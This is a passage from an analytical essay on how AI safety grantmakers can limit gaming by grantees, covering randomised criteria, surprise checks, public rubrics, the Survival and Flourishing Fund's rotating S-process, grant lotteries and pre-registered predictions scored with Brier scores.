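A funder that does not know its grantees cannot do this. Some groups find drafting easy, and at 7.2 a unit they would have reason to do only that. Letting each group choose between this offer and one with the rates swapped does not help, since each would pick the one that overpays its easier task. Ederer and colleagues proved that no menu of open offers with fixed rates per unit can get both kinds of group to work on both tasks. A more complicated open formula could match the coin toss at lower cost, but they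 excluded such formulas because they are hard to describe and understand.

The coin toss works best when grantees have only a slight preference between tasks. If drafting were 1.1 times as hard as writing papers instead of 1.5 times, Larkfield would do 2.8 units of papers and 2.6 of drafting, for a total of 5.4. The coin toss works worst when grantees barely mind risk. In the original example, Larkfield would go back to writing only papers if its risk aversion were below about 0.007.

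### A laboratory test

Randomness does not always reduce effort. In a single-task experiment, *Incentive contracts* (2024) compared ordinary payment per unit with a contract that cost the employer the same on average but paid out only some of the time. People worked harder when the chance of payment was 10%. At 30% and 50%, performance did not differ from that under ordinary payment. The subjects seem to have given the small chance too much weight, as lottery ticket buyers do.

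They also valued money in proportion to the amount, without the diminishing returns that lead Larkfield to insure itself in the model. Grantees have far more at stake, and someone who doesn't mind losing $10 in a laboratory may still be very cautious about losing the money that pays eight salaries. But an AI safety funder would be unwise to copy the 10% contract, since an organisation paid only one year in ten would close.

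### All-or-nothing grants

Renewal is usually a yes-or-no decision, which weakens the case for a coin toss. In the model, Larkfield's income rises with each unit of work, and it does some drafting so that it still earns something if the draw goes against it. When the prize is fixed and effort changes only the chance of winning it, Larkfield cannot insure itself like this, so it does whatever raises that chance most per unit of burden. Ederer and colleagues note that randomising would not lead even a cautious worker to balance the tasks in an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, where each task either succeeds or fails.

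A minimum standard restores some of the incentive. Suppose the funder renews Larkfield's grant if it has done at least 2 units of whichever task the coin picks. Doing 2 units of papers alone costs Larkfield 2 and gives it a 50% chance of renewal. Doing 2 units of each task costs 12.5 and makes renewal certain, which is worthwhile if Larkfield values renewal at more than 21. But if the funder can check both tasks, it doesn't need the coin, because an open rule requiring 2 units of each would get the same work from Larkfield as soon as renewal was worth 12.5.

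### Checking a few things without warning

Funders often can't check everything. In 2006, Edward Lazear studied the same problem in school testing, speeding and terrorism, and identified conditions under which authorities do better by keeping what they will check secret.

In a version for grants, Larkfield's annual report makes ten kinds of claim, and the funder can verify only two. Larkfield would lose 100 if it were caught inflating a claim. If the funder keeps its choice secret, each kind of claim has a 20% chance of being checked, so inflating it carries an expected penalty of 20. If inflating a claim would gain Larkfield 15, secrecy deters it from inflating any of the ten, whereas announcing the checks would deter it from inflating only the two being checked. But if the gain would be 30, secrecy deters none of the inflation, and the funder would do better to announce that it will check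 the two kinds of claim that matter most.

Hospital inspectors have tried keeping the date of their visits secret. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006 so that hospitals would keep up good care all year. A Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues found that unannounced visits were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety and Quality Culture*, a plan for a study of the Australian system. After a trial in 2017, Australia nonetheless made short-notice assessments, with perhaps 48 hours' warning, compulsory for all public and private hospitals.

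The Danish result is evidence against the idea that hospitals hide many faults before an announced visit, since surprise inspectors should then have found more. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because if the threat of a surprise visit had made hospitals more careful, there would also have been fewer problems to detect. The trial did not examine whether the staff's attitude to safety changed.

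A surprise check on an AI safety grantee would catch work that someone tidied up at the last minute. A funder could ask Larkfield on a Monday for last month's meeting notes, due by Wednesday, and Larkfield could not easily invent them in time. But its 80 coffees with junior staff really took place, so its notes would be in order even though it was still neglecting the bill.

### What a vague funder gets

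In Ederer and colleagues' model, the grantee knows what the coin can pick and believes that the toss is fair. If a funder says nothing, its grantees have to guess what counts, and their work depends on the guess. The table shows what Larkfield would do in the original example under different beliefs, with a reward of 12 per unit for whatever turns out to count. It includes the possibility that Larkfield thinks its popularity with insiders may count, and it treats courting them as being as easy as writing papers.

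| What Larkfield believes | Papers | Drafting | Courting insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and drafting have equal chances | 2.3 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Papers have an 80% chance, drafting 20% | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Papers, drafting and popularity have equal chances | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Papers will certainly count | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If Larkfield is more than about 92% sure that papers will count, it stops drafting. If it suspects that popularity matters, it spends over a third of its effort on something the funder does not want, and the useful work falls by half. This happens even if the funder's staff don't care about popularity, because they have never said what they care about.

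The last row shows what happens if the funder chooses papers as the measure early and somebody leaks the choice. Larkfield then writes twice as many papers as under the open rule, because the funder has tied the whole reward to that one measure. Keeping the criteria secret can therefore be worse than disclosing them if the choice leaks.

To get the model's benefit, a funder would have to publish a list of measures it would be glad to see grantees pursue, then make the draw in a way outsiders could check, for instance by using public lottery numbers. A funder that judges each case as a whole does neither. It may still discourage the crudest padding, since nobody is sure that an eightieth meeting helps. Some funders disclose part of their criteria. *Our grantmaking process*, an AI risk fund's page on how it chooses projects, lists a clear theory of change and a track record among the factors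 its grantmakers look for, but adds that they will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it good enough. Applicants learn what to write about, but not how much each factor matters.

### Green-Lowe's case for public rubrics

Green-Lowe published the replies his Center for AI Policy received from funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations, which get less favourable tax treatment. It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political aptitude. It did not say how high the bar was or give any scores. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them holistically. Green-Lowe could connect the reply to at most three of the six.

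He learned less from other replies. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. An evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund said they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, gave no reason.

He contrasts this with the homelessness grants he used to review. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised, 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the final ranking. Most programmes could work out from their own records whether they would be renewed.

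Green-Lowe complains mainly that he could not plan. He says that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected for their $2 million, he might have refused the money or redirected the work. He also thinks that grantmakers without written criteria come to favour whatever feels familiar. Many of them used to be researchers, and he estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He would let grantmakers overrule a rubric's scores if they explained why in writing. Outsiders can also correct written criteria. Green-Lowe, for example, objected to a disability charity's rubric that gave five times as many points for having disabled people in the leadership as for showing that anyone needed the project.

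He estimates that half a percent of the money would pay for all this. At a funder giving $100 million a year to AI governance, that would be at least $500,000, enough for a couple of full-time staff.

Of these arguments, only the one about grantees' planning requires the funder to publish its rubric in advance. A funder can guard against its staff's biases by privately writing down the criteria and scoring every applicant on them. Outsiders could criticise the rubric just as well if they saw it after the decisions. Only disclosure in advance gives grantees a target to game.

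Some facts are much safer to disclose than others, even when applicants want them for planning. A critic of the Long-Term Future Fund reported that its staff had admitted to holding policy work to a higher standard than other applications. If so, telling applicants would save them weeks of writing, and the worst they could do in response is relabel some lobbying as research. Disclosing a target for the number of meetings is riskier, because grantees may hold unnecessary meetings to reach it. Green-Lowe wanted both kinds of information, but the case for disclosing the first is much stronger.

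His evidence is limited because he headed an organisation that closed for lack of money, and because the letters show how little funders told him, not how they reached their decisions. But he sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders before publishing, and he says none of their corrections changed his main point.

### Why grantmakers stay vague

Only one of the replies Green-Lowe received, the worry about padded meetings, is an argument that vagueness protects against gaming. The others are reasons for having no formal criteria at all.

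One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria, though Green-Lowe found several that do. The manager also said that the fund deliberately brings together people with different principles. That is a reasonable way to avoid one person's blind spots, but applicants do not know whose principles they will be judged by. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could write down their own criteria without agreeing on a common set.

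Another manager once favoured comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe) they avert per dollar. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thinks a rough estimate would still be better than none. A rough estimate may well help the person who makes it, but publishing it as a target is riskier because applicants would learn which assumptions to exaggerate.

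Grantmakers are also short of time. Only 30 to 60 people in the world may be making AI safety grants, and many managers at the Long-Term Future Fund have other full-time jobs. One of them said they would love to send applicants more feedback if the fund had about three times the capacity, but ranked it below faster decisions. Lack of time explains why applicants get no personal feedback, but it is a weaker excuse for having no public criteria, which a funder writes once and can use for hundreds of applicants. Publishing criteria might save staff time if it prevented as few as fifty hopeless applications.

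### Secrets that insiders know

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post*, was an evaluator when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away $9.6 million in 2021. He accepted that applicants may behave more honestly when nobody knows which behaviour is rewarded. But he thought keeping the process obscure was generally a mistake, above all because it favours insiders over outsiders, who don't know how the process works.

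He therefore published ten pieces of advice for getting money, and stressed that they described what worked, not what he wanted applicants to do. They included asking for a lot of money, fitting into an existing category of good work, and associating with insiders without creating an obvious conflict of interest. He also urged groups to apply in the first place, since a hasty application took little effort and many good groups never applied.

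Few funders would put most of this advice in a rubric. Nobody at the fund had decided to reward large requests; this happened because of how evaluators entered their estimates and because high figures anchored their judgement. An informal process can have criteria that its staff never chose, and the people most likely to notice them are those who have been through the process or have friends who have. Keeping quiet about such criteria limits gaming to these people but does not prevent it.

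Publishing the advice has a drawback too, because everyone can now ask for too much. But if all applicants inflate their requests equally, the funder can discount them all. It can also fix the flaw, which is harder when only a few applicants know about it and don't want to mention it.

*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* proposed a form of openness that takes less work. A funder would record a few scores or yes-or-no answers for each application, showing why it did well or badly, and publish statistics about them. Applicants could perhaps also request some of their own scores by automatic email. From the statistics, Larkfield might learn, for example, that most of the policy groups the funder turned down had not shown that any official used their work.

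Kristoffersson concedes that applicants might use the figures to game the process, but argues that if the criteria are good proxies for value, both the applications and the projects behind them will improve. This assumes that the proxies stay good once people aim at them, which is in doubt. His argument holds better for evidence from officials than for citations. A group that learns it needs evidence from officials has to find one who will confirm that its work was useful, and the easiest way is usually to do useful work. Citations are easier to game, because a group that learns it had too few can trade them with its friends.

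## Changing the criteria and the judges from round to round

A hidden criterion becomes less effective once a funder publishes its grants, because grantees can study them to infer it. Manheim notes that employees almost always analyse the system that rewards them, and grantees have the same reason to.

Suppose Larkfield thinks its funder is equally likely to be secretly favouring papers or legislative drafting. It guesses that 70% of renewed groups would be heavy publishers if the funder favours papers, and 40% if it favours drafting. Of the first ten renewals Larkfield sees, seven go to heavy publishers. It should now be 86% sure that the funder favours papers, and ten more renewals with the same split would make it 98% sure. In the coin-toss example, Larkfield gave up drafting once it was about 92% sure, so twenty published grants are enough to make the secrecy ineffective. The Survival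 and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists more than eighty grants.

A funder can restore the uncertainty by changing what it measures, such as by counting papers one year and contributions to bills another. The order has to be unpredictable, because grantees would soon learn to plan around a fixed cycle. Changing the judges also changes the tastes and habits not written into a rubric. The funder can also leave some awards to chance, so that grantees have less to work out.

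### Tailoring work to a criterion that may not return

Suppose the funder picks one of four criteria at random each year, and last year it picked press coverage. Larkfield could spend $50,000 on a press campaign. If press coverage is picked again, the campaign will raise Larkfield's chance of renewing the $1.5 million grant by ten percentage points, which is worth $150,000. But press coverage has only a one in four chance of being picked, so the campaign's expected value is $37,500, which is less than its cost, and Larkfield should drop it. The campaign would be worth running only if that chance were above one in three.

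Larkfield could instead spend the $50,000 on several months of drafting with the committee lawyers. Suppose this raises its chance of renewal by four percentage points whichever criterion is drawn, since useful drafting also leads to some press coverage and some papers. That increase is worth $60,000. The campaign would be worth $90,000 more than the drafting if press coverage were the criterion every year, but under the random draw the drafting is worth $22,500 more.

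This depends on good work scoring on every criterion in the pool while each trick scores on only one. If drafting raised the chance of renewal by ten points only in years when the funder counted contributions to bills, it would also be worth $37,500, and Larkfield would have no financial reason to do it.

Rotation also works less well against tricks whose benefits last for years. If Larkfield spent the $50,000 on building friendly relations with journalists, and those relations lasted four years, it could expect press coverage to count in one of those years, and the investment would again be worth $150,000.

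### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund rotates its judges, whom it calls recommenders. Its method is the S-process, short for "simulation process".

1. The funder chooses the recommenders. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn approached people he thought would do it well, then settled on six using some rules of thumb and a random draw. He wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people. The 2026 rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund say that it draws up a list of candidates with its funders and invites people from it. They do not mention a random draw.
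2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do. In 2021 the curve had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value fell in between.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements in a series of meetings and revise their curves until the end of the last one.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs. In 2021 the most trusted recommender directed about twice as much as the least trusted.
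5. Software then gives the recommenders turns. In 2021 each turn put $1,000 into whichever application that recommender's curve valued most at that point, until the money ran out. Tallinn can still adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to direct between two applicants. She values the first dollar at 10 for Larkfield and 8 for a training programme, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The first $80,000 goes to Larkfield, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 8. The software then divides the rest between the two, so Larkfield gets about $133,000 in total and the programme about $67,000.

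Larkfield gets this money even if the other five recommenders think it is worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) says the design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

Opponents can argue against a grant, but their low scores do not block it. In an earlier round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), any recommender could keep an organisation off the public list but could not stop its funding. The next round's recommenders gave up that power. By the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) was using asterisks to mark grants that recommenders publicly disowned. The 2025 list has two asterisks beside the company Ovelle Bio, but the fund still recommended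 $667,000 for it.

Applicants with broad appeal can also win funding, because since 2024 the software has included a simulated recommender that averages everybody's curves. It directed about a tenth of the money in 2025, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research group.

The fund tells applicants that recommenders change every round and that it often changes the process too. It has added pledges to match other people's donations, and specialist tracks on freedom and fairness, each with three recommenders beside the six on the main track. But Mowshowitz (2026), who has been a recommender in four rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary screening. Some recommenders also stay on. According to a reply to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a 2026 essay on the method's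 weaknesses, three to six of the six to twelve recommenders typically return each year.

### Pleasing any one judge

Rotation gives less protection when a grantee needs to impress only one recommender. Suppose a quarter of possible recommenders are impressed by press coverage and the rest ignore it. With a single recommender, Larkfield's campaign has a one in four chance of working. With six chosen independently, the chance that at least one is impressed is 82%. The campaign is then worth about $123,000, if one impressed recommender can raise Larkfield's chances as much as the old criterion did. That is plausible because the six main-track recommenders directed an average of $2.5 million each in 2025.

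If Larkfield needed support from four of the six judges, its chance would fall to 4%. But a majority rule would equally reduce the chance of a small group whose excellent drafting only one judge in four can appreciate. The S-process exists partly to fund such work, and it cannot easily do so without also helping applicants who have found one judge's weakness.

Other recommenders provide some check. They can point out that Larkfield's press coverage has not advanced the bill, and Tallinn can give less money to a recommender who seems easily impressed. In 2021 one organisation lost part of a large grant because some recommenders thought its claims of impact rested on an invalid calculation, which it had not corrected when told.

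Oliver Habryka, who helped to develop the software, counts this criticism among the key benefits of the method. He contrasts it with foundations, where staff share a reputation and so have reason to show the donor a united front. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* objects that recommenders who compete for a donor's trust have even more reason to say what the donor wants to hear. Changing the recommenders does not remove that pressure, because Tallinn helps to choose every panel and decides how much money each member directs. He also publishes his priorities, and *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), which introduces a new platform based on the S-process, refers applicants to them and to more than six years of published grants. Grantees can therefore still use what they have learned about Tallinn when the recommenders change.

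Results can still vary greatly from one year to the next, as a comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows. The table includes some of the organisations whose recommended amounts changed most and two whose amounts hardly changed.

| Organisation | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
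| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $289,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $364,000 | $400,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $220,000 |
| All recommendations | $19.0 million | $34.3 million |

None of the people named as main-track recommenders in 2024 appeared on that track's list in 2025, which may help explain why the amount recommended for the Center for AI Safety fell by three-quarters while the total grew. New judges are a less likely explanation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's thirtyfold rise. Nearly all of its money came from the freedom track, where Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served in both years, and most of it was a matching pledge, a new option in 2025 that raised an applicant's evaluation. The swings show that last year's grant is a poor forecast of this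 year's, but they don't isolate the effect of rotation, because organisations' plans and other income also change. Nobody seems to have measured whether this unpredictability leads applicants to the fund to game their applications less.

### New tests and new inspectors

Schools have a similar problem. Education authorities reuse question formats, and sometimes questions, so that scores are comparable from year to year, but this also gives teachers a reason to drill pupils on old papers. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed matching each pupil against pupils in other schools who started the year at the same level, and paying teachers bonuses according to how many of these contests their pupils win. Only the order of the scores matters, so the authority can write a completely new test every year.

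A funder could likewise rank Larkfield against similar policy groups on that year's criteria alone. But the funder may know of only five groups like Larkfield, far fewer than the thousands of comparable pupils in a school system. If those five often work together, ranking them against one another gives each a reason to stop helping the others.

Field trials of the bonus scheme have had mixed results. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues tested it in 216 schools in western China (*Pay by Design*, 2019), where it raised achievement more than bonuses based on class averages or average gains. In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper found that simple bonuses for reaching set levels did at least as well as the scheme. These trials compared ways of paying teachers, so they don't show how much coaching a new test prevents.

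The evidence on changing the judges is more direct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 factory audits. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before. Auditors may go easy on managers they know, or stop noticing faults they have seen many times.

But familiarity also helps auditors. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm at least every nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that new firms put in about 17% more hours than usual in their first year, and that the accounts were of lower quality in the first three years than later. A grant evaluator needs even more background, because an audit firm can at least rely on common accounting standards. If an evaluator takes three years to understand Larkfield but leaves after one,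 the funder never benefits from that understanding.

### Drawing some grants by lot

In a partial lottery, judges reject the weak applications, fund the outstanding ones and draw lots among the rest. One argument for this is that peer review already depends partly on luck. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011) used scores from Australian medical research panels to simulate funding decisions with different panel members. Only 9% of applications always won funding and 61% never did, while for 29% the result depended on who was judging.

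Suppose 200 groups apply for 40 grants of $1.5 million. Under a strict ranking, moving from 41st place to 40th is worth the whole grant. In a partial lottery, the funder might give grants to the top 20 and let the next 60 draw for the other 20. A group that expects to finish around 40th gains nothing by polishing its application. But a group in 81st place can gain a one-in-three chance of a grant, worth $500,000, by moving up one place, and a group in 21st can gain $1 million. The lottery moves the temptation to game from the middle of the ranking to the two edges of the draw, and removes it only for groups that are confident of landing well between those edges.

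New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey published in 2020, 63% of applicants who responded found the lottery acceptable for those grants, but most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022, among applications that pass a quality threshold, and has reported more diverse applicants and winners. Neither result shows whether applicants exaggerate less under a lottery.

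For AI safety, the judges would first have to remove projects that might do harm, and experts often disagree about which those are. Unlike the other kinds of rotation, a lottery would give the funder a fair estimate of what the grants changed, because only luck separates the winners from the losers it would later compare. With 20 winners and 40 losers, the estimate would be rough, and some losers would find money elsewhere.

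### What rotation costs

Changing the criteria makes it hard to compare one year with another. If Larkfield scores 6 for press coverage one year and 8 for contributions to bills the next, nobody can tell whether it improved. Ranking groups within each year doesn't help, because everyone's rank could stay the same while the whole field got worse. The S-process has a similar problem even within a round, since one recommender's 10 may not mean the same as another's. A funder can reduce the problem by collecting one measure the same way every year without tying grants to it, or by asking new judges to score a few old applications along with the new ones.

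When a funder changes its judges, it loses knowledge about grantees. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical essay by a first-time recommender in the 2026 round, complains that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. Most of the recommenders were new to the job and received little training. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, but they changed the curves for some applicants after the essay's author objected. A recommender who may have been that person replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the essay's criticisms.

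The work is also too much for people with other jobs. The fund asked for 30 hours, but according to the essay the required tasks alone took much longer, and Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate each for interest, which allows 18 to 24 seconds apiece. The organisation that runs the process replied that applications had risen from about 120 to 200 in a year, and that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50. Its paid staff provide some continuity, as does a standing group of 30 to 40 people who screen applications and can make small early grants. But the same people may then screen an applicant such as Larkfield every year, which lets it learn what they look for.

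Judges who rush are easier to game. Someone with 20 seconds for an application will notice a famous name or a large number of meetings, but not that the meetings were coffees with junior staff. If rotation brings in judges who know less and have no more time, it could reward crude proxies like these more, even as it makes subtle tailoring less worthwhile.

*Lightcone Commons* tries to reduce the workload by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field. It pays them 2% of the money that follows their recommendations and plans a round every three months. It has announced many of its evaluators in advance, so applicants can read what they have written before applying. Keeping evaluators for several rounds could help them get to know the grantees better, but it would also give grantees more time to learn about the evaluators.

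Grantees can't plan when the criteria and judges change each round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes about five months from the application deadline to a decision, and it settles the total budget and each recommender's share only at the end, so even the recommenders can't tell an applicant what to expect. Larkfield would have to decide whether to extend its eight employees' contracts without knowing whether it will receive $300,000 or nothing. Advice from this year's recommender to spend more time on the bill also carries less weight if somebody else will be judging next year. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* makes this point about steering grantees, and a commenter adds that a person hired for three months can't promise money to someone who might start a new project.

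Longer grants would ease the planning problem. If the funder supported Larkfield for three years and rotated the judges only at renewal, Larkfield could keep its staff and would have less reason to tailor its work to the current panel's tastes. But a group that started to drift in its first year could continue for two more years before a new panel reviewed it.

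## Writing down the theory of change and its predictions before the grant

A funder can more easily spot a group drifting in the first year of a three-year grant if the group wrote down at the start what should have happened by then. Pre-registration means making a dated record of plans, measures and predictions before the work begins, so that nobody can change them without others noticing. Medical researchers began registering trials in a public American database in 2000. Psychologists and economists later adopted the practice to stop themselves from choosing their predictions after seeing the results. A funder can ask a grantee to register its theory of change in the same way.

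### What goes into the plan

Larkfield would give each step in its theory an observable sign, a deadline and a probability. It would also name a result that would count against the theory.

| Step | Observable sign | Deadline | Chance if earlier steps happen | Chance overall | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield writes usable clauses | The committee lawyers confirm that they worked from one | Month 6 | 70% | 70% | The lawyers say they lacked political support, and had enough text already |
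| The committee adopts a reporting duty | The published bill contains the duty, with wording traceable to Larkfield | Month 12 | 60% | 42% | The duty appears in somebody else's wording |
| The bill becomes law | The final text contains the duty | Month 24 | 40% | 17% | Lawmakers drop the duty over an objection that Larkfield claimed to have answered |
| Companies report incidents | The regulator has reports from at least three developers | Month 36 | 60% | 10% | Companies report only trivial incidents |

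Three of the four steps are more likely than not once the earlier ones have happened, but the chance that all four happen is only 10%. Someone who read the steps without the probabilities might well guess higher.

The last column covers cases that a list of targets would miss. For example, if the committee adopts a reporting duty that another group wrote, the funder gets the law it wanted, but Larkfield was wrong about its own role.

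The signs also have to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether they occurred. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found many too imprecise to judge. A promise that Larkfield will "shape the debate" by 2028 has the same fault.

### Which kinds of gaming this blocks

Suppose the committee publishes its bill without a reporting duty. If Larkfield has registered no plan, it can write in its annual report that its main aim that year was to place fellows in government, and point to the eight who found jobs. A registered plan would let the funder see that Larkfield had changed its stated aim.

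A plan also makes it harder to report only the successes. Suppose Larkfield pursues ten long shots, each with an independent 15% chance of success. It should expect one or two successes and has an 80% chance of at least one. A funder that hears only about successes will therefore probably have something to admire, even if the group is quite ordinary. With the list of all ten, the funder could see that two successes are about what the group predicted.

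But Larkfield can still choose easy targets. It could promise six papers and five placements, knowing that five of its applicants already have job offers. It could also register a sensible sign and then game it. For example, it could offer the lawyers a harmless definition they would have written anyway, so that some of the bill's wording can be traced to Larkfield.

### Lewars's proposal

Jack Lewars, who founded the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, proposed a lighter version of this in 2026. Before sending any money, the donor and the grantee agree in writing on a handful of targets, and the grantee puts a probability on each. They score the targets once a year and leave the failures in. In 2025 his firm drew up such a plan with an American climate advocacy group. It included these targets:

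| Target | Stated chance |
|---|---|
| Protect a loan subsidy and other funding at the Department of Energy | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Get a bill on the emissions intensity of goods through the House | 20% |
| Get the same bill through the Senate | 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan bill on permits for infrastructure in the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |

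Lewars points out that the group could easily have promised fifty meetings with lawmakers instead, and kept that promise even if the meetings achieved nothing. He thinks asking for probabilities catches both overambitious targets and trivial ones. Fundraising staff like to list impressive milestones, but the people who run the programme often give them modest odds. If a group puts 95% on everything, the donor should ask whether the targets matter. Sometimes they do, as when a health charity is 85% sure of reaching 10,000 people with a cheap treatment.

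He wants donors to judge grantees mainly on calibration, meaning whether the things they call 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time. One success in eight is fine if the donor and grantee both expected that rate. He also treats a refusal to set clear targets as a serious warning sign.

Even this plan includes a vague target. If the permitting bill fails, the group's fallback is to have laid the groundwork for passing a bill in the next Congress, with a 75% chance of success if the Democrats control the House. Almost any group could claim to have done that. The other targets are clear, but hundreds of people influence whether a bill passes, so a success shows little about what this group contributed. Lewars suggests ringing congressional staff to ask how influential a group was, which would help evaluators judge its contribution.

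### Half a day, or more

Lewars says a plan like this should take a grantee about half a day. A commenter who had done such reporting inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own targets. The commenter suggested that the major donors agree on a shared vocabulary.

Lewars answered that he had been on the charity side too, and that reporting on the climate plan would take less than ten minutes because each target needs only a "passed" or "didn't pass". He conceded that most grantees then want to explain why they missed a target, and that he might be oversimplifying. He agreed that funders should share targets, and thought they should negotiate this among themselves because grantees have less power to ask for it.

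They seem to have been timing different tasks. Marking five bills as passed or failed takes minutes, but agreeing on the five targets can take several meetings, and Larkfield would also need the committee lawyers to confirm what they used. Lewars has a stake in the answer, since his firm employs a specialist in this work and he advises that donors who give more than $1 million a year pay for such expertise.

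The money at stake is small either way. An employee's working day at Larkfield costs about $800, so spending ten working days on reporting to five funders would cost about $8,000, or half a percent of the budget. But those days would probably come from the director and the senior analysts, who are the people the committee lawyers want to talk to.

### Why accuracy alone rewards timid targets

Funders usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Larkfield says 70%, it scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't.

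Suppose the true chance is *p* and Larkfield states *q*. Its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so Larkfield gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it thinks a target has a 25% chance but says 60% to impress the funder, its expected score worsens from 0.1875 to 0.31.

Honest forecasting does not reduce the other term, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for a target with a 95% chance and 0.1875 for one with a 25% chance. A group that registers only near-certainties can therefore expect a score about a quarter as high as that of an equally honest group with ambitious targets. If the funder renews grants on accuracy, it will favor the group with the safer targets. A group could get the same expected score by listing events that have a 5% chance of happening and that it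 has no intention of working on.

The incentives get worse once the plan is on file. After predicting a 25% chance of success, Larkfield scores 0.0625 if it fails and 0.5625 if it succeeds. Lower scores are better, so if only accuracy counted, Larkfield would be better off failing. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether it rains, a grantee can always make failure more likely by trying less hard.

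Scores from different sets of targets are also not comparable. Even if every probability in the climate group's table were exactly right, the expected average score for the five targets would be about 0.205. A funder might mistake that for poor forecasting, when it only reflects the difficulty of the targets.

### Weights and outside probabilities

Giving more weight to important targets can reduce the pressure to avoid hard ones, but only if the weights apply to success. Suppose a grantee has a 25% chance of getting a clause into the bill, which the funder values at 20 points, and a 95% chance of publishing six papers, which it values at 1. If the funder multiplies the Brier scores by these weights, the expected penalty is 3.75 for the clause and 0.0475 for the papers, so the pressure grows. If it awards the points for success instead, the clause is worth an expected 5 points and the papers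 0.95.

The funder can then subtract the plain Brier score as a small penalty for inaccuracy. The clause is now worth about 4.8 points in expectation and the papers 0.9. Larkfield still does best by stating its honest probability, and meeting a target always scores higher than missing it, as long as every target is worth at least one point.

Science funders face a similar choice between safe projects and valuable long shots. In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin (2023) observe that common ways of reviewing proposals leave the value of different outcomes implicit, and they want reviewers to weigh value and probability explicitly. In *Predicting Progress* (2024), the Federation of American Scientists describes a pilot of this approach, which it ran because the usual review process at American agencies is biased against riskier proposals. Setting the weights would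 be harder in AI safety. Somebody has to decide that a clause is worth twenty times as much as six papers, even though some experts think the clause would do harm, and grantees will argue for high weights on whatever they do well.

Another remedy is to have outsiders set the probabilities. Suppose outsiders give the clause a 15% chance, and Larkfield earns 20 points times the difference between the result (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and 0.15. If the clause's real chance is 25%, Larkfield can expect 2 points. It can expect none from the six papers, because outsiders can also see that they are 95% likely.

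This method has a weakness, because Larkfield knows more than the outsiders. If the lawyers have already accepted the clause privately, its real chance may be 95%, and Larkfield can expect 16 points for work it finished before the grant began. Larkfield would have a reason to keep quiet until the outsiders had made their forecasts, so the outsiders would need to speak to the lawyers themselves.

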